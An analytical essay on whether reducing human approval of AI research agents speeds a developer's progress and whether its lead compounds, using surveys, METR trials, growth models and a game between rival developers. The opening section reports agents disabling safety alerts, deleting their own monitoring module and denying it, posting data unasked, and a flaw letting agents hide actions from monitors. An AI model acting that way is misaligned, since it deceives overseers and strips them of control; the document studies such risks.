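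Approval could have helped more with the federal websites. Condon reports that agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and then posted it elsewhere online without being asked. A rule that agents must ask before publishing would have covered this without slowing their searches.

The October incidents are the best argument for requiring human approval at some steps. According to Clubic, one agent turned off alerts to OpenAI's safety team and another removed its own monitoring module, then denied doing so. OpenAI says both had interpreted ordinary coding instructions as permission. Requiring a person to approve any change to the monitoring code would have added a check where it was needed, and most coding tasks would never require that approval.

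### Whether the incidents wipe out the gain

One argument that incidents cancel out the advantage of loose supervision is how often they happen. OpenAI halted development of its most capable models twice in three months and told the Associated Press that it expects to "hit pause" again. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't verified the fixes.

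The losses could also grow as models become more capable. A developer that had to abandon a model would lose far more than two weeks. According to Kahn, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who see a widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. According to Exame's summary, the options under discussion include halting the training of even more advanced models.

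The argument that incidents are a modest setback rests on OpenAI's response. OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, having improved its containment and monitoring. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document the safety of any frontier RL run before continuing it. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. But they apply to a run or a stage of development, and an agent can still take thousands of actions between checks.

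This second view fits the known incidents better, at least as an argument against approving every step. But OpenAI's experience doesn't support minimal supervision either, since the company had to add reviews and continuous monitoring after its looser arrangements failed. A developer that had introduced those controls earlier might have avoided some of the lost weeks while giving its agents nearly as much freedom. It is unclear how many, because no developer has published incident rates for similar agents under strict and loose supervision.

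## How much faster research has become

A developer pulls ahead of its rivals only if its models improve faster, and writing much more code or running many more experiments may speed up that improvement very little.

### From more code to better models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, combined from many benchmarks. From past models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency helps as much as an equal gain in compute, so:

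points gained in a year = 6.5 × ln(growth in training compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency)

If a developer's training compute grows fourfold each year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold, its models gain 6.5 × ln(12), or about 16.2 points a year. Those growth rates are close to the historical estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Now suppose the developer adopts agents and its staff merge eight times as much code. Much of the new code is for tools and cleanup that staff would have skipped before, so each person's research output only doubles (an invented figure). Compute for experiments grows no faster than before. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute, total research effort rises by a third. If algorithmic progress speeds up by the same third, the models gain about 18.5 points a year.

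| Quantity | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged | 1 | 8 |
| Research output per person | 1 | 2 |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 4.3-fold |
| ECI points gained in a year | 16.2 | 18.5 |

Eight times as much code has made the models improve about 15% faster. If output per person had risen fourfold instead, the models would improve about 27% faster. Both estimates assume that a shortage of chips holds research back. Without that limit, fourfold output per person would make the models improve 2.3 times as fast.

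Activity can also change much more abruptly than research does. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed a sharp rise in AI spending per researcher in late July, and guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Their research is very unlikely to have improved by the same factor within days.

### What staff believe they have gained

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

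People find this question hard partly because AI changes which tasks they choose. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. Suppose it takes a day instead of two weeks of work by hand, so the researcher is ten times as fast on that task. Without AI, they might have drawn a few charts in an hour and moved on, so the dashboard hasn't made the research ten times as productive. Anthropic tried to avoid this by asking only about the kinds of project people would have worked on anyway.

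METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For three questions about value, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. One question was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would have to hire to replace them.

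If Anthropic's staff overstated their gains in the same proportion, the fourfold increase in output they reported would mean about 1.9 to 2.7 times the value. That correction may be too large, since Anthropic's question already excluded some of the extra work.

The value estimates may also be too high. METR's own staff, who knew how badly people had judged their speed in an earlier study, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see finished work from two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

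The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, reported 2 times in March 2026 on the same question, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The upward trend is more believable than any of the three numbers, but it also relies on people's memory of how useful much weaker tools were.

Epoch AI asked three AI models, rather than workers, to estimate how long one experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex code. By their estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a contributor merged work that would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours. But this method would still count the dashboard as two weeks of work, even if it was worth only an hour.

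### METR's trials of experienced developers

The strongest reason to distrust these self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They felt roughly 20% faster, overestimating the benefit by about 40 percentage points. The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who already knew their code very well. It is now mainly of historical interest, but the difference between how fast people feel and how fast they work is still a problem for every later survey.

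In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. A fourfold speedup would have cut the time by 75%.

METR doesn't trust these results, because the trial often missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

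A trial can miss a large speedup if developers leave out the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and three that each take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten tasks take 74 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the developer 3.7 times as fast. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks, the trial will show no speedup.

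Agents also made tasks harder to time. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and then couldn't say how long the original task had taken. Any study of approval delays would have the same problem, since a person waiting for an agent, or an agent waiting for a person, may have other work to do.

METR concluded that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. It planned shorter and more intensive trials, trials with fixed tasks, and better surveys. The survey of 349 workers followed in May, but METR again warned that people's answers may not match reality, so these studies have not yet produced a reliable estimate of how much current agents help.

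### METR's objections to Anthropic's risk report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also relied on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with this conclusion but finds Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. METR instead based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

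Only sixteen employees took the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

Five of the sixteen staff surveyed at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, and then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. It also pointed out that staff may be more reluctant to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's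 review, but it allowed publication and removed nothing.

METR's most important objection for a race between developers is that research can accelerate greatly before AI automates all of it. If agents did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction, research would not be fully automated, but progress could be far faster than before. A developer that sets goals and otherwise leaves its agents alone would work in almost exactly this way.

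In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic judged that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. It separately judged that the model did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

This doesn't contradict the staff poll. In the example above, quadrupling output per person made models improve only 27% faster, far short of a doubling. Anthropic's judgement is therefore consistent with a moderate acceleration, which could still matter a good deal to a rival. Anthropic also both set the threshold and decided whether its model had crossed it.

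### Whether models are improving faster

If agents have made research much faster, models should be improving faster than before agents came into wide use. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. The scores of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rose at a nearly constant rate of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Code had been available for a year by then, but the rate had not noticeably changed.

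Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above the line, a lead of about five months at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that came out soon after, was only about 1 point above it. Mythos Preview could mark the start of a faster trend, or Anthropic may just have used much more compute to train it.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam doubts that a runaway acceleration is near. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates that the feedback from better models to faster research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He also sees no sign yet that progress has sped up, and takes OpenAI's data to show that agents can automate only short pieces of research, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later summary on *Noahpinion*, the blog that published his essay.

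Naam's argument is fairly strong against a sudden explosion but much weaker against the possibility that one developer gains a modest advantage. Even a feedback loop far too weak to sustain itself can let a company do 20% more research than its rival.

The strength of the loop is also uncertain because estimates of it may depend on staff surveys. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point raised output by about 9% if staff became four times as productive over that range, but by about 4% if they became only twice as productive.

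In its October 2026 assessment, METR instead concluded from Anthropic's version of the index that the company's progress had accelerated in late 2025, *Noahpinion* reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

That would be 80% of the increase in speed, not 80% of all progress. If the rate had risen from 10 points a year to 15 (invented numbers), AI would account for 4 of the 5 extra points. Without AI, the rate would have been 11, so AI would have made progress about 36% faster. Ruling out training compute also leaves other possible causes, such as more staff or more experiment compute. METR's access to internal data might help separate these, but Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking.

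For most developers, outsiders can't even rule out that faster growth in training compute explains the faster progress. In the example at the start of this section, compute alone brought 9 of the 16.2 points gained each year. Agents raised the total to 18.5 by speeding up algorithmic progress, but the developer could have reached the same total without them if its training compute had grown 5.8-fold a year instead of fourfold. Scores would rise equally in both cases, so outsiders would need data on the compute used to train the models to tell which had happened. Cunningham and colleagues note that such data have been scarce since 2024. *Noahpinion* also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has cost more, which suggests that greater spending explains at least part of the acceleration.

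The effect of dropping approvals would be even harder to see. If it raised output per person by another 10% in the same example, models would gain 18.8 points a year instead of 18.5. That 0.3-point difference is less than a third of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

### A study that could measure the effect of human gating

No study compares AI developers by how much human approval they require. Anthropic's comparison of customers with and without auto mode comes closest, but it counts pull requests, and Anthropic didn't assign the mode at random.

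A developer could run a randomized trial on its own research. It would give each of a few hundred small projects the same model and number of chip-hours, then randomly assign each project one of three review rules. Under the strictest rule, a person approves every action. Under the intermediate rule, a person approves the plan and any experiment above a set size. Under the loosest rule, a person sees only the finished result.

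A separate team would then test every improvement on a larger model, without knowing which rule had produced it, and measure how much training compute it saved. An improvement that came from a bug or a lucky random seed would probably save nothing. The developer would also record how long agents waited, how many hours reviewers spent, how many chip-hours went to abandoned experiments, and whether any agent exceeded its instructions. The trial would need to run for several months, because some mistakes cause damage only after other work depends on them.

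METR's experience suggests some precautions for a trial comparing strict and loose supervision. Researchers would have to submit all their projects before learning which rule applied to each, or they would keep the most promising ones out of the trial. Abandoned projects would have to count as producing nothing. The groups would also have to keep their code and findings separate until the end, or a strictly supervised project could copy a loosely supervised one's discoveries.

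If the value of a project typically varies by half the average, a comparison of two rules would need about 63 projects under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% difference, and about 390 to have the same chance of detecting a 10% difference. A developer with thousands of agents could run that many small projects, but not that many large training runs, where review could save the most compute.

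## Whether a faster developer's lead would compound

Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If one developer improved at that rate and another started level with it but improved 20% faster, the faster developer would be 2.8 points ahead after a year. Its rival would take another 2.4 months to reach that score. After two years the lead would be 5.6 points, or 4.8 months, and it would keep growing by the same amount each year rather than compounding.

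Even this takes more than a 20% advantage in research, because part of each year's gain comes from larger training runs. In the earlier example, the developer gains 16.2 points a year, 7.1 of them from algorithms. If only that part came 20% faster, the lead after a year would be 1.4 points, or about one month of progress.

A lead compounds only if being ahead makes a developer faster still. Better agents may find improvements sooner, and those improvements make the next agents better. But the leading developer also runs out of easy improvements first, which slows it down.

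### When feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues compare these effects using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, usually by leaving harder problems to solve. They also produce more capable models, which then help with the search. The total elasticity is the sum of both feedback loops:

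total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability)

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the total elasticity is above 1. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles while staff and chips stay the same. If the total elasticity is 0.8, the developer then adds efficiency 1.74 times as fast as before, but its percentage growth rate falls by 13% because the base has doubled. If the total elasticity is 1.2, the developer adds efficiency 2.3 times as fast, and its percentage growth rate rises by 15%.

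Economists have found a direct effect well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more researchers. AI can avoid this pattern only if better models speed up research enough to make up the difference.

To estimate whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three quantities whose product must exceed 1:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
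|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year |
| Effect of algorithms on capability | 6.5 | ECI points gained when efficiency rises about 2.7-fold |
| Effect of capability on research | Must exceed 0.15 | 1 divided by 6.5 |

Each extra ECI point would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported covers 16 points, which implies 9% a point, well below that threshold. To reach it, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

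The result is sensitive to the growth estimates used. The threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole training process. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold, since OpenAI increased the share of its research compute for coding models 100-fold in six months. If total inputs also grew tenfold a year, the threshold would return to 15%.

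The 9% is also an average over about fifteen months of releases, and the effect has probably been rising. If staff output doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, each of the last 4 points would have been worth about 19%, well above the threshold. Other errors would make the 9% too high. The staff poll probably overstates the gain, and it measures output per person, which is only one input to research.

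In their note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is some evidence that AI research isn't yet in self-sustaining acceleration, but a modest change in one uncertain input would reverse that conclusion.

### What weak feedback does to a lead

Suppose one developer always does 20% more research than its rival, perhaps because its agents wait less, while both add staff and chips at the same rate. Its algorithms improve 20% faster at first, but the difference in speed shrinks because it reaches the harder problems sooner. With a return to research of 1 and no help from AI, its algorithms end up 20% more efficient than its rival's and the gap stops growing. At equal training compute, the same inputs as before give a lead of 6.5 × ln(1.2), or about 1.2 points.

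Feedback from better models makes the final lead larger:

eventual lead = 6.5 × ln(1.2) / (1 − f)

Here f is the strength of the loop through better models, divided by the strength it would need to sustain itself. The 9% estimate gives an f of about 0.56 and an eventual lead of 2.7 points, or 2.3 months of progress at 14 points a year. If f were 0.9, the lead would reach about 12 points, or ten months. If f were 1 or more, the formula would set no limit on the lead.

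A developer can therefore gain a good deal from feedback without self-sustaining acceleration, but its lead is limited. If the 9% estimate is roughly right, a fixed 20% research advantage adds about two months of progress in total, rather than two months every year.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes a similar threshold but separates two things that approval rules could change. One is how much of an improvement survives the development process, and the other is how long it takes to return as faster research. His reproduction number is:

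R = (surviving share × gain) / difficulty

The gain is how much a more capable model would raise later research productivity if none of the improvement were lost. The surviving share is the part of that gain that reaches the next model after evaluation, integration and training. Difficulty is the rate at which research becomes less productive as the easier improvements run out. A small lead grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

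Suppose the gain is 1.6 times the difficulty (an invented figure). If half of the gain survives, R is 0.8 and a small lead fades. If 80% survives, R is 1.28 and the lead grows. At 62.5%, R is 1 and the lead stays the same.

R doesn't give the speed, which depends partly on the delay before an improvement starts to help with research. When research moves very fast, the delay becomes the limit:

growth rate = ln(R) / delay

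At an R of 1.28, a small lead doubles in about 11 months if the delay is 4 months, and in about 22 months if the delay is 8 months. A developer can shorten these times only by reducing the delay or raising R, not by doing more research.

At a more ordinary pace, the lead grows much more slowly. Suppose harder problems alone would halve a small lead in a year. Burtsev's full equation then gives a doubling time of 4.6 years with a 4-month delay and 5.6 years with an 8-month delay. With the 4-month delay, the lead would be 35% larger after two years. If R were 0.8 with the same delay, the lead would take about six years to halve and would be 21% smaller after two. In a race that lasts a year or two, it may matter little whether a developer's R is above or below 1.

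This also makes it hard to tell whether a developer has passed the threshold. One developer could pass it without visibly accelerating, while another could improve quickly by adding chips and staff even though its R is well below 1. Burtsev chose his parameters to illustrate the possibilities, and nobody has measured the surviving share, the gain or the difficulty at a real developer.

### How human gating changes the surviving share and the delay

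An agent that works without approval can still have a low surviving share if much of its output fails evaluation or never reaches the next model. Burtsev points out that a developer can keep people closely involved and have a high share if they evaluate and integrate the agents' work efficiently.

The invented cases below keep the gain at 1.6 times the difficulty and use the fast-research limit, where delay matters most.

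| Review | Surviving share | Delay | R | Time for a small lead to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and agents make few errors | 0.8 | 4 months | 1.28 | 11 months |
| None, and errors spoil more of the work | 0.7 | 4 months | 1.12 | 24 months |
| Careful review of the main results | 0.8 | 4.5 months | 1.28 | 13 months |
| Slow review of everything | 0.8 | 8 months | 1.28 | 22 months |
| A backlog leaves good results unused | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.8 | Never; it shrinks |

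In this case, review that raises the share of the potential gain that survives errors from 0.7 to 0.8 is worthwhile even if it doubles the delay. Review can do this only if the errors it catches would otherwise lose a tenth of the potential gain. If agents make very few errors, review only adds delay.

Waiting for approval would rarely double the delay by itself. Step-by-step approval added ten hours to the 20-step job described earlier. Thirty such jobs, each depending on the last, would add 300 hours, close to the extra half month in the table's third row. Most of the delay would still come from the months spent preparing and training a new model.

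The backlog in the last row is a bigger danger for a strictly gated developer. If agents produce more good work than reviewers can read, some of it is reviewed too late for the next training run and some is never used. Burtsev expects that limits on human review and experimental capacity could lower the surviving share as output grows. If a developer adds agents without adding reviewers, its growing lead might therefore start to shrink, even though each agent works as well as before.

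### Reasons a lead might last

A developer can use its best model for research before selling it. If the model makes its researchers faster, the developer starts work on the next generation with an advantage that its rivals can't buy. Burtsev's simulation has three laboratories that share little knowledge, with the leader starting at an R of exactly 1 and the others below 1. Small differences in how well each laboratory uses its own models add up, and the gaps between them gradually widen.

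Revenue creates another feedback loop, because a developer with a better model can attract more customers and spend the money on chips and data for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies. If extra revenue paid for 20% more training compute, the next model would gain about 1.2 points, the same gain that the 20% advantage in research produces without feedback. This loop could make a lead compound even if agents never became good enough to sustain an acceleration on their own.

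But developers still pay for much of their research with investors' money. A follower whose investors expect it to catch up can buy chips that its current revenue wouldn't cover. Local opposition can also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that opponents forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues think that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in capability and power if the loop through better models became self-sustaining. They cite a METR pilot study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has given a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor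 by the end of 2028. Even then, progress could slow with each generation if the remaining problems got harder fast enough.

### Reasons it might fade

Harder problems can end a period of compounding quickly. If R is 1.28, difficulty has to rise by only 28% to bring R down to 1, where compounding stops. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R rises modestly above 1 and falls back below it within a few years. The developer keeps what it gained, but a follower that later goes through the same period can gain much the same. A breakthrough such as a new model design could start another period of compounding, and the leader may not be the one to find it.

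Agents may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each takes half the compute, even unlimited progress on one can only double overall efficiency, by Amdahl's law. The leader would pull ahead for a while and then have to wait for progress on the other process, which would give its rival time to catch up. Better filtering of pre-training data could have a similar effect, because it seems to bring a one-time gain.

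Long training cycles hold back the leader too. If the leader finds an improvement to pre-training just after starting a large run, it may have to wait for the next run to use it. A rival that finds the same improvement a month later, but has not yet started its own run, may use it first.

The spread of ideas is probably the most important of these limits. Suppose two similar developers each have an R of 1.28 from their own work, and each improvement also helps the other developer with a strength of 0.4 on the same scale. An extra point of progress by the leader then produces 1.28 points for itself and 0.4 for its rival, so a one-point lead shrinks to 0.88 of a point even though both developers are accelerating. With these numbers, the lead grows only if the spread has a strength below 0.28.

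The spread of methods between two developers can also let both accelerate when neither could alone. If each had an R of 0.7 from its own work and added 0.4 to the other's, their combined R would be 1.1, while the gap between them would have an R of only 0.3. In Burtsev's simulations, three developers that share heavily take 2.8 years to go from his lower capability threshold to his higher one, while the secretive laboratories take 6.1 years. A developer that wants a lasting lead might therefore have to give up some speed to keep its methods secret.

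### Changes of lead since 2024

No model since GPT-4 has built a lasting lead on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4 stayed at the top for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 later models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Developers held first place for longer than individual models did. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, only nine of the 17 changes in first place were from one developer to another, because new OpenAI models often overtook older ones. OpenAI held first place on about 80% of the days between February 29, 2024 and June 9, 2026. Anthropic and Google each overtook it twice before June 2026, and OpenAI regained first place within 12 weeks each time.

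If OpenAI's lead had been compounding, its margin over the best rival should have widened. The scores in the same data show no such trend:

| Date | OpenAI's best model | Best rival | OpenAI's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2024 | o1, 142.7 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | 7.5 points |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Grok 4, 146.9 | 3.1 points |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | 2.0 points |
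| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Claude Opus 4.7, 155.9 | 5.8 points |
| June 9, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | −0.8 points |

OpenAI released a model on each of the first four dates, so its margin on those dates is near its largest. The scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so the last row is a tie. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's data put GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead of Fable 5. Even so, a 5.8-point margin disappeared in less than seven weeks, whereas the slower 20% lead at the start of this section would take about two years to grow that large.

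The largest margin, in December 2024, followed an advance in method. In September, OpenAI had released the first two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. About four months later, by January 20, 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a reasoning model, R1, that scored higher than both. Google passed OpenAI's stronger successor, o1, at the end of March, a little over three months after o1's release.

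The gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is another measure of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, up from three months and 7 points in its earlier estimate. The small increase could be noise, and it is much less than steady compounding would produce.

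Four months may be too short an estimate of the lag, though. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap takes about seven months to close. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, reached a level that the best closed models had passed about seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and a September finding of a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The lag seems to depend on the skill.

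According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Access to chips could explain much of this lead, so it isn't good evidence that faster research compounds.

This record fits the case against a lasting lead better than the case for one, but it has two serious gaps. Most of it comes from before agents did much of the research, so it can't rule out that compounding has begun since. It also leaves out models that Epoch AI couldn't score, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so a developer that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than the index shows.

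If rivals can always match what the leader had four months earlier, its lead can never exceed four months. A developer that gains 2.4 months on them each year would reach that limit in 20 months. If copying takes seven months, the limit rises to seven months, and reaching it would take nearly three years. The same lead would be larger in points if progress were faster. At 14 points a year, a four-month lead equals less than 5 points, but if agents tripled the pace of every developer, it would equal 14.

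## What rivals can and cannot know about each other's pace

When a developer decides how closely to review its agents' work, it has to guess what its rivals have decided. It can see their products and buildings, but very little of their research. If it overestimates their speed, it may drop checks it would otherwise have kept.

### Signs that outsiders can see

| Visible sign | When it appears | How it can mislead |
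|---|---|---|
| Model releases | Often months after the company starts using the model | The company may have a better model that it hasn't released |
| Benchmark scores | Usually with the release | Companies can leave out weak results, and extra training compute raises scores too |
| Hiring | When staff update their online profiles | Agents can make a company need fewer researchers or want more |
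| Data centres | During construction, before any model trains there | The building doesn't show how the company divides its chips |
| Voluntary reports | Weeks or months after the work | The company chooses what to measure and when to publish |

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the few known cases of delayed release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022 the company already had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. Research tools can stay hidden for longer. Google, for example, used a scheduling rule found by its AlphaEvolve agent for over a year before announcing it.

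These delays distort how developers see each other. Suppose two developers are level, both improve by 14 ECI points a year, and both release each model six months after finishing it. If each compares its own newest model with the other's newest public one, each will think it is 7 points ahead. If one instead assumes that its rival holds models back for a year, it will think it is 7 points behind.

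Headcount is also ambiguous. Chan and colleagues note that outsiders can follow hiring through sites such as LinkedIn, and that a company might cut its research staff if agents could do the work. But until agents can do all of it, each remaining researcher becomes more valuable, so a company with very good agents might instead hire faster. A change in funding or strategy could also lead to either cuts or faster hiring.

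Data centres are the earliest sign of a rival's pace and the hardest to hide. They show how much computing a company could do, but not whether it uses 5% or 50% of its research chips to run agents.

Company reports come closest to describing the research itself. Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's September disclosure unusually granular, and the disclosure's main figures were only about three weeks old when it came out. But rivals can't count on OpenAI to publish another report or to use the same measures if it does.

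### What stays inside the company

Unreleased models are the biggest unknown. Stix and colleagues argue that a company might stop selling its best model because using it to do researchers' work could become worth more than the revenue from customers, and because selling it would give competitors the same help. They point to Safe Superintelligence, which plans a safe superintelligence as its first and only product. If it keeps to that plan, its rivals will see no releases until then. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the best-known models, have kept releasing models through 2026, and both depend on revenue to pay for chips.

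Rivals also cannot see the agents' daily work. When a company releases a model, customers and independent researchers find its faults and discuss them in public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals.

Approval rules are also hard for rivals to see. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues found no public evidence about what permissions companies gave the models they used internally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published much more about how they monitor their agents, but neither has published a full list of what an agent may do without approval. A company's public product is a poor guide to its internal rules because its researchers may use versions with fewer safeguards, including models that never refuse a request.

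Outsiders can't tell whether a model's higher score came from efficiency gains or more spending. Prices aren't reliable evidence either. A developer that halves the compute needed for a given level of capability might charge less, but a developer could also cut prices by accepting a lower profit.

### A game between two developers

A simple game shows why these unknowns matter. Two developers each choose whether to review their agents closely or loosen their review, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoffs in invented units, and its rival's payoffs follow the same pattern.

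| | Rival reviews closely | Rival has loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Review closely | 5 | 1 |
| Loosen review | 4 | 3 |

Here the developer prefers to review closely if its rival does too, because loose review leads to incidents and wasted experiments. But it does worst if it reviews closely while its rival reviews loosely and moves faster.

Let p be the probability it gives to its rival having loosened. Its expected payoffs are:

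close review = 5(1 − p) + 1p = 5 − 4p

loose review = 4(1 − p) + 3p = 4 − p

If a developer thinks its rival will loosen review with probability p, close review is worth 5 − 4p to it and loose review is worth 4 − p. Close review is therefore better only if p is below one third. At p = 0.4, close review is worth 3.4 and loose review 3.6. If both developers hold this belief, both will loosen review and get 3 each, even if neither is reckless and both would have preferred to review closely and get 5 each.

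An ambiguous sign can be enough to change a developer's decision. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its rival has loosened its review at 30%, and then learns that the rival's agents are running many more hours. If such a rise is twice as likely at a company that has loosened its review, the chance goes up to 6/13, or 46%. Given what it knows, the developer now does better by loosening its own review, even if the rival has in fact only bought more chips. A credible statement of the rival's approval rules could prevent this mistake, but if it confirmed that the rival had loosened its review, the developer would loosen its own too.

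Now change the 4 to 6, so that a developer gains by being the only one to loosen:

| | Rival reviews closely | Rival has loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Review closely | 5 | 1 |
| Loosen review | 6 | 3 |

Each developer now does better by loosening review, whatever its rival does, so both loosen and get 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and disclosure alone doesn't help, because a developer that knows its rival reviews closely has even more to gain by loosening.

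A penalty can change this result. If inspectors catch some of the developers that loosen review, and fines average 1.5 across all that loosen, loosening yields 4.5 against a careful rival and 1.5 against a loose one. Close review is then better when p is below one half. If the average penalty is above 2, close review is better whatever the rival does.

Which game developers are playing depends on how much speed they gain by loosening review. The first game describes their situation better if a shortage of chips limits the gain to a few per cent and one incident can cancel it. The second fits better if labour can easily replace compute, or if a small lead compounds. Developers may disagree about which game they are in. One that believes it is in the second will loosen review, and a rival that believes it is in the first will follow if it finds out.

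### When knowing a rival's position raises the risk

The game concerns what developers know about each other's conduct. They may also learn how capable a rival is, and that knowledge can have quite different effects.

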